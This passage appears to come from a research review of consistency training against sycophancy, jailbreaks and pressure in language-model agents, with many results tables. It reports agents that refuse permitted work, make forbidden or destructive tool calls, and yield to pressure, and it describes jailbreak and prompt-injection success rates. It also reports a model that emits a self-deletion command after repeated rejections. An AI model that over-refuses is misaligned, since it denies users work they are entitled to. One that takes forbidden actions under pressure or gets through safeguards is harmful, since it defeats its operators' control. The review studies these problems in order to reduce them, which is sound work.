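The best evidence on accumulated pressure comes from the rejection experiment by Gautam and colleagues. For each of 25 ordinary requests and 15 puzzles, they rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times in a row, using neutral messages unrelated to what it had written. A second model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

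In one variant, the instructions told the model that it could output a command to delete itself. According to Gautam and colleagues, it did so in a substantial fraction of conversations with rejections, but never in those without. BCT almost entirely removed the escalation, lowering the average frustration score on the puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54, and eliminated the self-deletions. ACT and the two other internal methods made the behaviour slightly worse.

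A destructive command after repeated failure is close to what the database agent does when its other options run out. But the model here used no tools, so its command was only text and never ran. The training targets were calm replies, and the main score measured how the model sounded, so an agent could learn to sound calm and still delete the archive at step 40.

Gautam and colleagues then tested whether training against one problem helps with others. They picked three models they considered successful and measured each on several problems, with lower scores being better on all of them.

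| Training | Bias towards suggested answers (share left) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% | 4.50 |
| Matching MLP states, on sycophancy | 4% | 47% | 5.91 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 42% | 51% | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 94% | 87% | 0.54 |

The model that had learned to stay calm became much easier to jailbreak. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrating puzzle but does harm when the model should refuse. Similarly, training the database agent to carry on patiently through failed calls could make it less likely to stop and ask, so its training targets should include runs in which the right response is to stop.

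In the third row, training on jailbreaks made the model less sycophantic and less frustrated, but no more resistant to jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues read the improvements as helpful transfer, though it would be odd for a lesson to transfer when the model hasn't learned it. The improvements may instead have come from fine-tuning on the model's own answers. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, such fine-tuning reduced sycophancy somewhat even without cues. The table has no control model that would settle the question, and all its results come from one base model.

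### New kinds of cue

An agent will meet pressure that its developers didn't think of. Gupta and colleagues compare most directly how well the methods work on new cues, though only on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. The table shows how often a misleading cue made a model abandon an answer it got right without the cue. In each cell, the first figure is for Gemma 2 2B and the second for Llama 3.1 8B.

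| Training | Suggested answer (trained) | Earlier wrong answer in the chat | Argument for a wrong answer | Average of five new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 / 56% | 79 / 75% | 74 / 51% | 55 / 42% |
| BCT | 12 / 35% | 39 / 58% | 82 / 74% | 42 / 42% |
| ACT | 24 / 24% | 68 / 62% | 67 / 42% | 48 / 33% |
| Attention matching | 26 / 27% | 77 / 64% | 69 / 45% | 49 / 35% |
| Rate matching | 9 / 4% | 37 / 26% | 51 / 21% | 28 / 19% |

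Every method worked better on the trained cue than on new ones. On Llama, BCT made no difference on average across the new cues, because it helped on some and hurt on others. After BCT, both models were more easily swayed by an argument for a wrong answer. An agent trained this way could therefore be more easily influenced by a manager who argues that nobody needs the old orders.

Rate matching did best on all the new cues shown, though its bias toward answer D inflates its lead on Gemma. One of these cues, an earlier wrong answer in the chat, resembles an agent's record of its own steps.

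### The same cue in a different place

Gupta and colleagues also moved the suggestion away from its trained position at the start of the prompt. The next table shows how much of the suggestion's original effect each method removed at four positions, again for Gemma and then Llama. A negative figure means the suggestion became more effective.

| Training | Before the question (trained) | Before the answer options | After the options | End of the prompt |
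|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95 / 72% | 89 / 46% | 40 / −15% | 18 / −21% |
| ACT | 92 / 93% | 79 / 70% | 13 / 10% | 9 / 7% |
| Attention matching | 91 / 92% | 78 / 67% | 6 / 7% | 3 / 5% |
| Rate matching | 92 / 97% | 92 / 92% | 54 / 75% | 38 / 62% |

Only rate matching on Llama kept most of its effect after the options. For Gemma, rate matching's figures in the last two columns fall to 18% and 10% under the stricter count that removes the preference for D.

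Suggestions near the end of a prompt tend to be stronger, so Gupta and colleagues also compared suggestions that had been about equally effective before training. On Llama, ACT removed 82% of the effect of suggestions placed before the options, but only 17% for those placed after. New wording mattered much less than position, since most methods worked almost as well on phrasings that were not used in training when the suggestion came before the options.

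One reason may be that training leaves the underlying weakness in place. In both models, a few attention heads pass a cue's influence on to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they had without the cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, about the same share as in the original models. ACT and attention matching seem to work mainly in earlier layers, perhaps by reducing how much of the cue reaches these heads. That adjustment may not work when the cue appears in an unfamiliar place.

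A developer who adds all the pressure to the opening request could therefore end up with an agent that resists pressure only in that position. The obvious remedy is to vary the position during training. When Gupta and colleagues did this with BCT on Llama, a suggestion at the end of the prompt lost at least half its effect, whereas ordinary BCT had strengthened it. But the varied training also halved the protection at the start. Spreading only 1,213 training questions over four positions may have left too few for each.

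Position affects other problems too. Gupta and colleagues point out that frustration training made Gautam and colleagues' model better at resisting a persona when the biographical facts came before a question, but worse when they came after it.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained an agent on neutral and pressured versions of the same risky tool task and then tested it on new kinds of pressure. Tajdini and colleagues trained agents with tools but varied only the tools. Lee and colleagues trained on unsafe decisions in long tasks without pressure, and Gautam and colleagues studied pressure over many turns without tools. The claim that consistency training makes agents more cautious under pressure is therefore still an inference.

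The experiment would be feasible with existing methods. A developer could train the database agent and agents in other settings on deadlines and threats, then test them in new situations with demands from a superior and repeated failures. Some of the pressure should arrive late in the run, through an email or a tool result. Each situation would need several neutral runs to show how much the agent's behavior varies without pressure.

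Two comparison models would show where any improvement came from. The first would be trained on the same safe runs paired with neutral prompts, as in Chua and colleagues' control. The second would be rewarded for safe actions in the pressured versions, with no comparison between versions. Developers who can already recognise a safe action would have little reason to use consistency training if it did no better than the second model.

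A large effect would take relatively few runs to detect. If about 20% of runs are unsafe, some 200 runs of each model are enough to measure the difference between two models to within 8 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points, about the size of the gain from CIPR's consistency terms, would take roughly 3,100 runs of each. At two minutes a run, that is about 100 hours of server time per model, although many runs could be done in parallel.

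## What it costs in refusals, task completion and general ability

Consistency training can make a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. In the jailbreak experiment by Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all attacks after BCT, but it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Agents trained to stay cautious under pressure might similarly ask needless questions and leave work unfinished, but nobody seems to have measured this.

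### The jailbreak experiment

Irpan and colleagues trained on harmful HarmBench requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run that best combined resisting HarmBench attacks with answering requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse.

They then tested the chosen models on four other sets. ClearHarm (1,068 prompts) and WildguardTest (2,040) contain harmful requests with jailbreaks, including some kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. The other two sets contain harmless requests. XSTest has 86 questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process, and the subset of WildJailbreak used here has 105 requests written like jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stale targets came from Gemini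 2.0 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that worked | WildguardTest attacks that worked | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stale targets | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT and DPO gave similar protection, and both made the model refuse many more of the WildJailbreak requests. ACT barely changed how many of those the model refused, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked. The XSTest scores are harder to interpret because each request counts for 1.2 points. BCT's fall of 11.6 points is ten requests, and ACT's fall of 8.1 points is seven, which could easily be chance.

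The downside was much smaller in the Gemma models. Each cell below gives the share of ClearHarm attacks that worked, then the share of WildJailbreak requests answered.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 95.2% | 71.3 / 93.3% | 88.8 / 98.1% | 76.4 / 97.1% |
| BCT | 2.1 / 92.2% | 3.5 / 90.5% | 33.7 / 92.4% | 11.0 / 89.4% |
| ACT | 16.9 / 93.3% | 13.5 / 95.2% | 72.4 / 100% | 56.3 / 100% |
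| DPO | 2.2 / 88.6% | 1.8 / 88.5% | 20.8 / 91.4% | 5.6 / 76.2% |
| Stale targets | not tested | not tested | 3.9 / 81.9% | 6.1 / 69.9% |

On Gemma 2 27B, BCT stopped almost as many attacks as it did on Flash and lowered the WildJailbreak score by about three points. Strong protection therefore doesn't have to mean a 25-point drop. ACT gave good protection with little loss on the two Gemma 2 models, but most attacks still worked on Gemma 3.

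General ability followed the same pattern. After BCT on jailbreaks, Flash's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 85.4%, Gemma 3 4B's stayed at 65.9%, and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 81.4% to 82.7%. These changes are far smaller than the worst losses Han and colleagues saw with BCT.

### Could harmless examples repair the damage?

The filter may explain many of the extra refusals, because it left BCT with only jailbreak prompts to train on and only refusals as targets. A model can match those targets by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. This would also explain why Flash's scores fell more on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests are written like jailbreaks, than on XSTest.

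To keep the database agent from learning a similar shortcut, its training set should include pairs in which the right action is to go ahead. For example, the agent could have to clear a cache that rebuilds itself, in one prompt with a demo in ten minutes and in the other without.

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix the over-refusal. Developers commonly do this, but the researchers didn't try it because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. The idea is plausible, but ordinary harmless requests may not be enough. The model has to learn that the style of a jailbreak isn't itself a reason to refuse, so some of the harmless examples should be written in that style.

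The way they chose the models also contributed. They ranked runs by the harmonic mean of safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2sh}{s+h}$$

This score rises faster when the lower of the two numbers improves. On the test sets, the original Flash resisted 42.5% of attacks on average and answered 93.8% of harmless requests. From there, an extra point of safety raises the score about five times as much as an extra point of helpfulness, so runs with large safety gains tend to rank higher. Irpan and colleagues report that some other BCT settings protected less against attacks but also reduced helpfulness less. A developer whose users rarely send jailbreaks could reasonably choose one of those.

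Testing the repair would take more data. With 105 requests, the 95% interval around BCT's 73.1% on WildJailbreak runs from 64.4% to 81.7%. Measuring the difference between two models to within 5 points would take about 500 requests per model. When the researchers checked the automatic judge by hand, they agreed with only 79% of its verdicts on whether the model had refused a harmless request, compared with 91% of its verdicts on unsafe answers. The judge also didn't rate the quality of the answers the model gave to harmless requests.

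Training on one problem can also change how often a model refuses on another, but the evidence on frustration training is contradictory. In Gautam and colleagues' comparison across problems, BCT on frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Their detailed results for Gemma 3 27B report the same two figures as refusal rates on ClearHarm, which would mean that the training made the model harder to jailbreak. In those detailed results, ordinary instruction tuning raised refusals to 65%, so about 40% of BCT's effect came from fine-tuning in general. The three internal methods lowered refusals to between 34% and 39%. Until someone resolves the conflict, the result is poor evidence that training an agent to stay calm weakens its refusals.

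### Agents that refuse permitted work

Some agents already refuse a lot of permitted work without any consistency training. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built four versions of each task with the same tools and a similar workflow: ordinary harmless work, risky-looking work that the user may authorise, routine-looking work that requires a forbidden action, and openly harmful work. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges scored each whole run. The table shows six of the 17 systems they tested.

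| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly safe but finished fewer than a third of the authorised tasks. Kimi K3 was just as safe and finished twice as many, so a model can be this safe without failing so often. Comparing the two Qwen models suggests that many of the failures come from excessive caution. The uncensored version, which refuses less, completed 90.2% of the tasks, so the ordinary version probably has the skill to complete most of them.

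Yang and colleagues count a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step while it still had a safe action that could lead to success. For example, the database agent over-refuses if it won't clear the cache because the word "delete" appears in the request, but stopping because the server is down is an ordinary failure.

Such behaviour also makes a poor anchor, and the caution gap wouldn't show the problem, because a refusal isn't an unsafe action.

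Making an agent more likely to refuse in general is a crude way to prevent unsafe actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Ekagra Gupta (2026) found a direction associated with refusal in the activations of five models and strengthened it. This nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

Refusals in chat also don't reliably predict what an agent will do. Gupta's models made forbidden tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The XSTest and WildJailbreak figures therefore can't replace a test of an agent's actions.

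Safety and task completion can improve together. Yang and colleagues trained a small separate model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action, using information from the run so far. Across ten systems, completion of authorised tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 points on average, and safe handling of forbidden tasks rose by 5.4.

### Rewarding completed work

Two other studies trained tool-using agents to be safer and measured the drawbacks. Neither used consistency training, since they didn't train on clean and cued versions of the same request, but they show how a training signal can handle unnecessary refusals and whether safer behaviour lasts through later training.

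Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks. Their agent plans, may write out a safety check, and then acts or calls a special refusal tool. It attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fmt}} - \max\!\left(0, \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

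The first term gives one point for each comparison won and half a point for each tie, for a maximum of 3. The second gives up to 2 points for correct formatting. The last penalises turns whose length $L$ exceeds 400 tokens. The judge is instructed to favour immediate refusal of harmful tasks, to count refusing a harmless task as wrong even when the tools fail, and to favour helpful completion in doubtful cases.

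The researchers tested three small models on two benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty. AgentHarm's score for harmless tasks leaves out any the agent refused. The third column multiplies that score by the share of tasks attempted, so that each refusal counts as zero.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless score, refusals as zero (0–1) | Harmless tasks completed, second benchmark |
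|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87% | 13 → 15% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 90 → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89% | 13 → 23% | 0.57 → 0.54 | 44 → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88% | 43 → 19% | 0.44 → 0.61 | 78 → 91% |

Phi-4 refused far too often before training. Training largely corrected this, but the model also refused fewer harmful tasks afterwards, and malicious instructions inserted in its prompt succeeded more often (28%, up from 19%). Qwen3's completion rate on the second benchmark almost doubled, apparently because the model stopped getting lost in its own reasoning. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, it used 262 tokens per turn, down from 1,172, so the length penalty may explain much of the improvement. Qwen3 also refused more harmless tasks after training.

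Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the safety check and the refusal tool without training them. On AgentHarm, GPT-5 then refused 24% of harmless tasks and GPT-4o refused 19%, though neither had refused any before. With refusals scored as zero, GPT-5's score fell from 0.68 to 0.55 and GPT-4o's from 0.80 to 0.61. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that usefulness did not fall, because completion on the second benchmark stayed high.

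Refusals of harmful and harmless tasks rose together, even though the reward discouraged needless refusals. Qwen2.5 refused 59% of harmful tasks and 7% of harmless ones when trained without the explicit safety check. With the check and a judge that scored each attempt separately, it refused 79% and 10%. With the full method, it refused 87% and 15%. The quality of the harmless work it attempted also rose, from 0.42 to 0.54 and then 0.61, so the extra refusals did not make the agent less useful overall on these tasks.

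Safety training didn't damage Qwen2.5's tool use either. Its accuracy on ordinary multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

This kind of reward could complement consistency training, because a judge that reads the whole run can penalise the database agent for refusing to clear a cache. The developer could use the reward on harmless tasks and consistency training on risky ones.

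### Does caution survive later training?

Developers often keep training a model after they have made it safer. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests whether training for helpfulness undoes the safety gains, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. In one task, similar to the database example, the user's disk is almost full, and the agent has to free as much space as possible without deleting important files.

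Plaut collected runs from 27 models and model variants and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. He used DPO to train four small models to prefer the safer run, the more helpful run or the run with the higher average of the two scores. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. The table shows his scores, averaged over the four models and both automatic evaluators, for the stronger of his two training settings.

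| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

He measures what survives by comparing the safety score $S$ after both stages with the scores after each stage alone:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness}}}{S_{\text{safety}} - S_{\text{helpfulness}}} \approx \frac{2.24-1.48}{2.39-1.48} \approx 84\%$$

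The caution may have survived only because the helpfulness training was weak. That training barely changed the original models' helpfulness, which was 2.21 compared with 2.22. Plaut doubts this explanation but acknowledges that he hasn't ruled it out. Nobody knows whether caution from consistency training would survive more effective helpfulness training.

The safety training had a clearer downside, reducing helpfulness by a third. This may be because training on safety scores alone gives the agent no reason to prefer checking to refusing. Under Plaut's scoring, a flat refusal typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, asking the user and offering clear options gets 3 and 2, and checking first and then acting safely gets 3 for both. After the training, helpfulness averaged 1.48, below the 2 that an agent would typically get by always asking.

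Across all the training combinations, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both at once showed the same trade-off, possibly because it had far fewer usable pairs. The tasks don't force this trade-off, since GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness.

With BCT, the developer can avoid this problem by choosing target responses in which the agent checks first and then finishes the job safely, rather than ones in which it refuses.

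### Four costs to count

An evaluation of a retrained agent should include harmless tasks, with and without pressure, and count four costs on them:

- *Unfinished harmless tasks* are those the agent abandons or refuses although it had a safe way to finish.
- *Needless questions* ask for something the agent could have found out itself, or that wouldn't change what it should do.
- *Extra steps* are additional tool calls on tasks that the agent would have finished anyway.
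- *Lower tool accuracy* means more calls to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments.

Existing benchmarks show how to identify needless questions. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat an earlier one or ask for information already in the task. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details the agent can infer from the user's history from those only the user knows. When its tests added a phase for asking questions, agents completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

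People find low-value questions more tiring than long ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators chose the more tiring of two conversations with equal numbers of questions. The value of the questions predicted their choice 73.6% of the time, while the number of words predicted it only 56.7% of the time, close to chance. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that questions also compete for attention when one person supervises several tasks. However, an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. The database agent, for example, could ask about the backup and clear the cache while it waits.

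Asking questions helps when an agent lacks information, but only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%. When the budget exceeded 16 questions, runs got longer but didn't succeed more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) forced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. On 38 tasks that involved finding information, the average run grew from 41.1 to 49.1 steps, with no clear change in completion. On 36 tasks that involved taking an action, completion fell from 58% to 47%, though this could be chance.

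Justified caution can also lower an agent's completion score. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent drafted an offer for $1,800 and left it unsent, and the automatic checker gave it zero. An evaluation should record user-requested stops and abandoned tasks separately.

These side effects matter more when the training is rarely needed. Suppose the database agent handles 1,000 tasks a week, and ten of them are risky and involve pressure. Training lowers its rate of unsafe actions on those ten from 40% to 10%, which prevents three a week. It also makes the agent stop on an extra 5% of the other 990, or about 50 tasks. If each stop is a question that takes the engineer two minutes, she loses 100 minutes a week, which is a small loss compared with three archives. If each stop is a refusal that leaves her with an hour of work, she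 loses more than a full working week, and her company may well go back to the agent without this training.

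## Whether a trained model still responds to valid reasons

Caution training can also go wrong on tasks that really are risky. In the third version of the database example, the engineer attaches a backup log and approves the deletion. If the agent still asks whether it may delete the archive, she has no further evidence or approval to offer. An agent with selectivity would disregard her demo and delete the archive on the basis of the log.

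The consistency loss does not reward a model for responding to valid reasons. It is lowest when the model behaves the same with and without the added text, whether that text is misleading or correct. For example, if a model answers B to a question whose correct answer is C, BCT still trains it to answer B when the user suggests C.

Even if the developer keeps the backup log out of the pairs, the right response in every pair is to disregard the added text. The agent could learn to disregard pressure or to disregard whatever an engineer adds to a request, and the loss would be the same either way. Chua and colleagues saw a possible sign of the second when their model got worse at following instructions that look like mistakes.

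### Right and wrong suggestions lose the same influence

Gupta and colleagues tested suggestions that name the correct answer. They took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when it had no suggestion. They added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong answer to each question, before the answer options. The table shows how often the models gave the suggested answer before and after training.

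| Training | Gemma 2 2B, correct | Gemma 2 2B, wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6% | 57 → 5% | 63 → 24% | 57 → 17% |
| ACT | 66 → 9% | 58 → 4% | 66 → 18% | 57 → 15% |
| Attention matching | 66 → 12% | 59 → 8% | 66 → 21% | 56 → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61 → 11% | 56 → 4% | 58 → 5% | 56 → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points, and chance could easily explain all but one of the eight differences.

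BCT sometimes trained the models to reject correct suggestions, because the training target was the answer the model gave without the suggestion. Of the 1,213 suggestions in the training data, 239 were correct. The target differed from the correct suggestion in 144 of those cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

The result is less worrying for agents than it looks, because the correct suggestions gave the model no valid reason to follow them. "I believe the answer is C" contains no evidence, and the model didn't know the answers to these questions, so it had little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. Even before training, it followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than incorrect ones. The experiment shows that consistency training doesn't teach a model to recognise when a suggestion is right, but not that a trained agent would ignore evidence such as a backup log.

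The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Size may not explain the results, since Gupta and colleagues cite similar ones from two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The short answers may matter more. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can. An agent usually reasons before it acts, so it may lose less of its ability to correct itself.

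### Targets that take the suggestion into account

Gupta and colleagues tried to repair BCT by changing its targets. Their first method, Bayes-BCT, treats each suggestion as evidence with a fixed reliability $r$. It samples the target answer $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid q, h) \propto p_0(a \mid q)\,L(h \mid a), \qquad L(h \mid a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a = h \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

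Here $p_0(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ without a suggestion, $h$ is the suggested answer, and $K$ is the number of options. With four options and $r = 0.8$, the suggested answer is the target 80% of the time if the model would have picked it 25% of the time without the suggestion, and 39% of the time if the model would have picked it only 5% of the time.

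The second method, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct labels. It keeps the model's own answer as the target if that answer is right. If its answer is wrong but the suggestion is right, the method uses the correct answer instead. It drops all other examples.

The next table shows how much less often Gemma followed each kind of suggestion after training, in percentage points averaged over all positions in the prompt.

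| Training | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38 | 30 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT ($r = 0.8$) | 28 | 19 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24 | 23 | 1.06 |

Both repairs preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but mostly by weakening the whole effect. Neither came close to meeting the preset criterion for selectivity, a ratio of 0.5 or less. On Llama, neither clearly reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

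Bayes-BCT had little chance of success with this data. Only 20% of the training suggestions were right, which is no better than picking one of four options at random. Setting $r$ to 0.8 therefore trained the model to trust unreliable suggestions. At $r = 0.25$, the formula leaves the original probabilities unchanged, so the method becomes ordinary BCT.

Gold-gated BCT probably teaches the model to follow suggestions when it is unsure, including wrong ones, because in the examples it keeps, the suggestion is right every time the model's own answer is wrong. On questions that Gemma couldn't answer alone, the gold-gated model followed correct suggestions 21% of the time and wrong ones 11%, compared with 6% and 5% for BCT. It was slightly more selective than BCT, but it also followed wrong suggestions about twice as often.

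### When the user supplies evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic test that gives the model actual evidence. After the model answers a question, it receives one of two follow-ups. One is pressure, in which the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The other is a reference note that supports the correct answer. The paper measures how often pressure makes the model abandon a correct answer (*yielding*) and how often the note makes it correct a wrong one (*updating*).

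They trained four open models with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. This was not consistency training, but training a model to keep correct answers under pressure has the same aim. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Each cell gives the change in yielding to pressure, which should be negative, then the change in updating on evidence, which should be positive.

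| Questions | Trained only to resist pressure | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Suppressing sycophancy can seriously harm a model's ability to update on valid reasons, but it doesn't always. On the fact-checking questions, training to resist pressure eliminated most of the model's responsiveness to evidence, which had been about 80%. On little-known facts, the same training improved responsiveness.

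Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. In nine of those 12, the model also updated less on at least one of two forms of evidence, though some drops were only a point or two. Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B did worst, yielding more on all four question sets after training against pressure, perhaps because it had yielded least to begin with.

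In the other form of evidence, the user presented the note's content as her own view. On the algebra questions, training against pressure reduced Llama's updating by 53.2 points in this form, compared with 18.3 points when the same content came as a reference note. The model may have learned to discount the user herself. That would be a problem for the database agent, because the engineer who mentions the demo also supplies the log and the approval.

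Ma and colleagues think the two behaviours are hard to separate because they rely on the same parts of the model. Of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. The average activation shifts from pressure and from evidence also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of around 0.6. But the researchers measured both shifts against a conversation with no follow-up, so part of the similarity may come simply from receiving a second message.

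*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) similarly argues that a sycophantic model uses its ordinary ability to learn from the conversation but gives the user's claim more weight than the evidence supports. If that's right, training should teach the model to weigh claims by their evidence, and a loss that only rewards consistency can't teach that.

### Cues that are right half the time

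The mix of right and wrong cues in the training data also affects what a model learns. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on two-option questions, each with a claim about what most people believe. The claim was right half the time, so always following it would do no better than guessing.

When the claim was wrong, a properly formatted response earned 1.6 points for the correct answer and −0.4 for the claimed one. When the claim was right, the correct answer earned 1.1 points and the other answer −0.2. The table shows the model's accuracy on new subjects, including when the claim was about expert opinion, a kind of claim not used in training.

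| Claim in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority, right | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Majority, wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Expert, right | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Expert, wrong | 73.1% | 75.6% |

Before training, a correct majority claim raised accuracy by about 7 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 7. After training, the correct claim still raised accuracy by about 7 points, but the wrong one had almost no effect. The drop in accuracy from wrong expert claims grew from 4 points to 9, because accuracy improved more without a claim than with a wrong expert claim. The test had 432 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

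When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on wrong claims, it became more likely to keep its answer when a claim was wrong (84.2%, up from 63.6%) but less likely to keep it when the claim was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). The model had apparently learned to oppose claims, and an agent could similarly learn to stop whenever it faces a deadline.

Balanced cues prevent that shortcut, but they don't teach a model to weigh evidence. The researchers intended ignoring the claim to be the best strategy, but their rewards favor disagreeing with it. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.70 points by disagreeing and 0.35 by agreeing. The results for majority claims show no sign that this did harm.

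### Training a model to change its mind when it should

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on examples of resisting persuasion and examples of accepting it. Two language models debated trivia questions, producing several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned points if its answer was correct and for every correct answer later in that branch of the debate. The researchers paired high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and trained on these pairs with DPO, using equal numbers of cases in which the model should resist and cases in which it should give in.

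They then measured how often a model kept a correct answer when the other debater argued for a wrong one, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when the other debater was right. Each cell shows the two rates in that order.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 66% | 27 / 59% | 55 / 62% |
| Resisting only | 65 / 22% | 55 / 19% | 51 / 14% |
| Accepting only | 21 / 63% | 28 / 57% | 42 / 66% |
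| Both | 53 / 59% | 62 / 60% | 80 / 69% |

Training the models only to resist pressure made them less responsive to valid reasons. Training that balanced resisting pressure with accepting valid reasons made the two Llama models better at both. The largest model had the highest rates on both tests, even though all the training dialogues came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The 8B model seems to have decided whether to switch answers by comparing how plausible the two were. Its probabilities for its current answer and the proposed one alone predicted its choice with 96% accuracy. That works for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer when someone else gives it. It wouldn't help the database agent, which can't know from its training data whether this particular archive has a backup and has to judge the available evidence.

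Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, studied that kind of judgement. A model first forms an answer from several clues. A source then contradicts it and states its own reliability $r$, the probability that its report is correct. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and there are only two options, the odds in favour of the source's answer are

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

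These odds exceed 1 when $r > p$, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than its own answer. If $r = 0.75$, the model should switch when $p = 0.70$ but not when $p = 0.80$.

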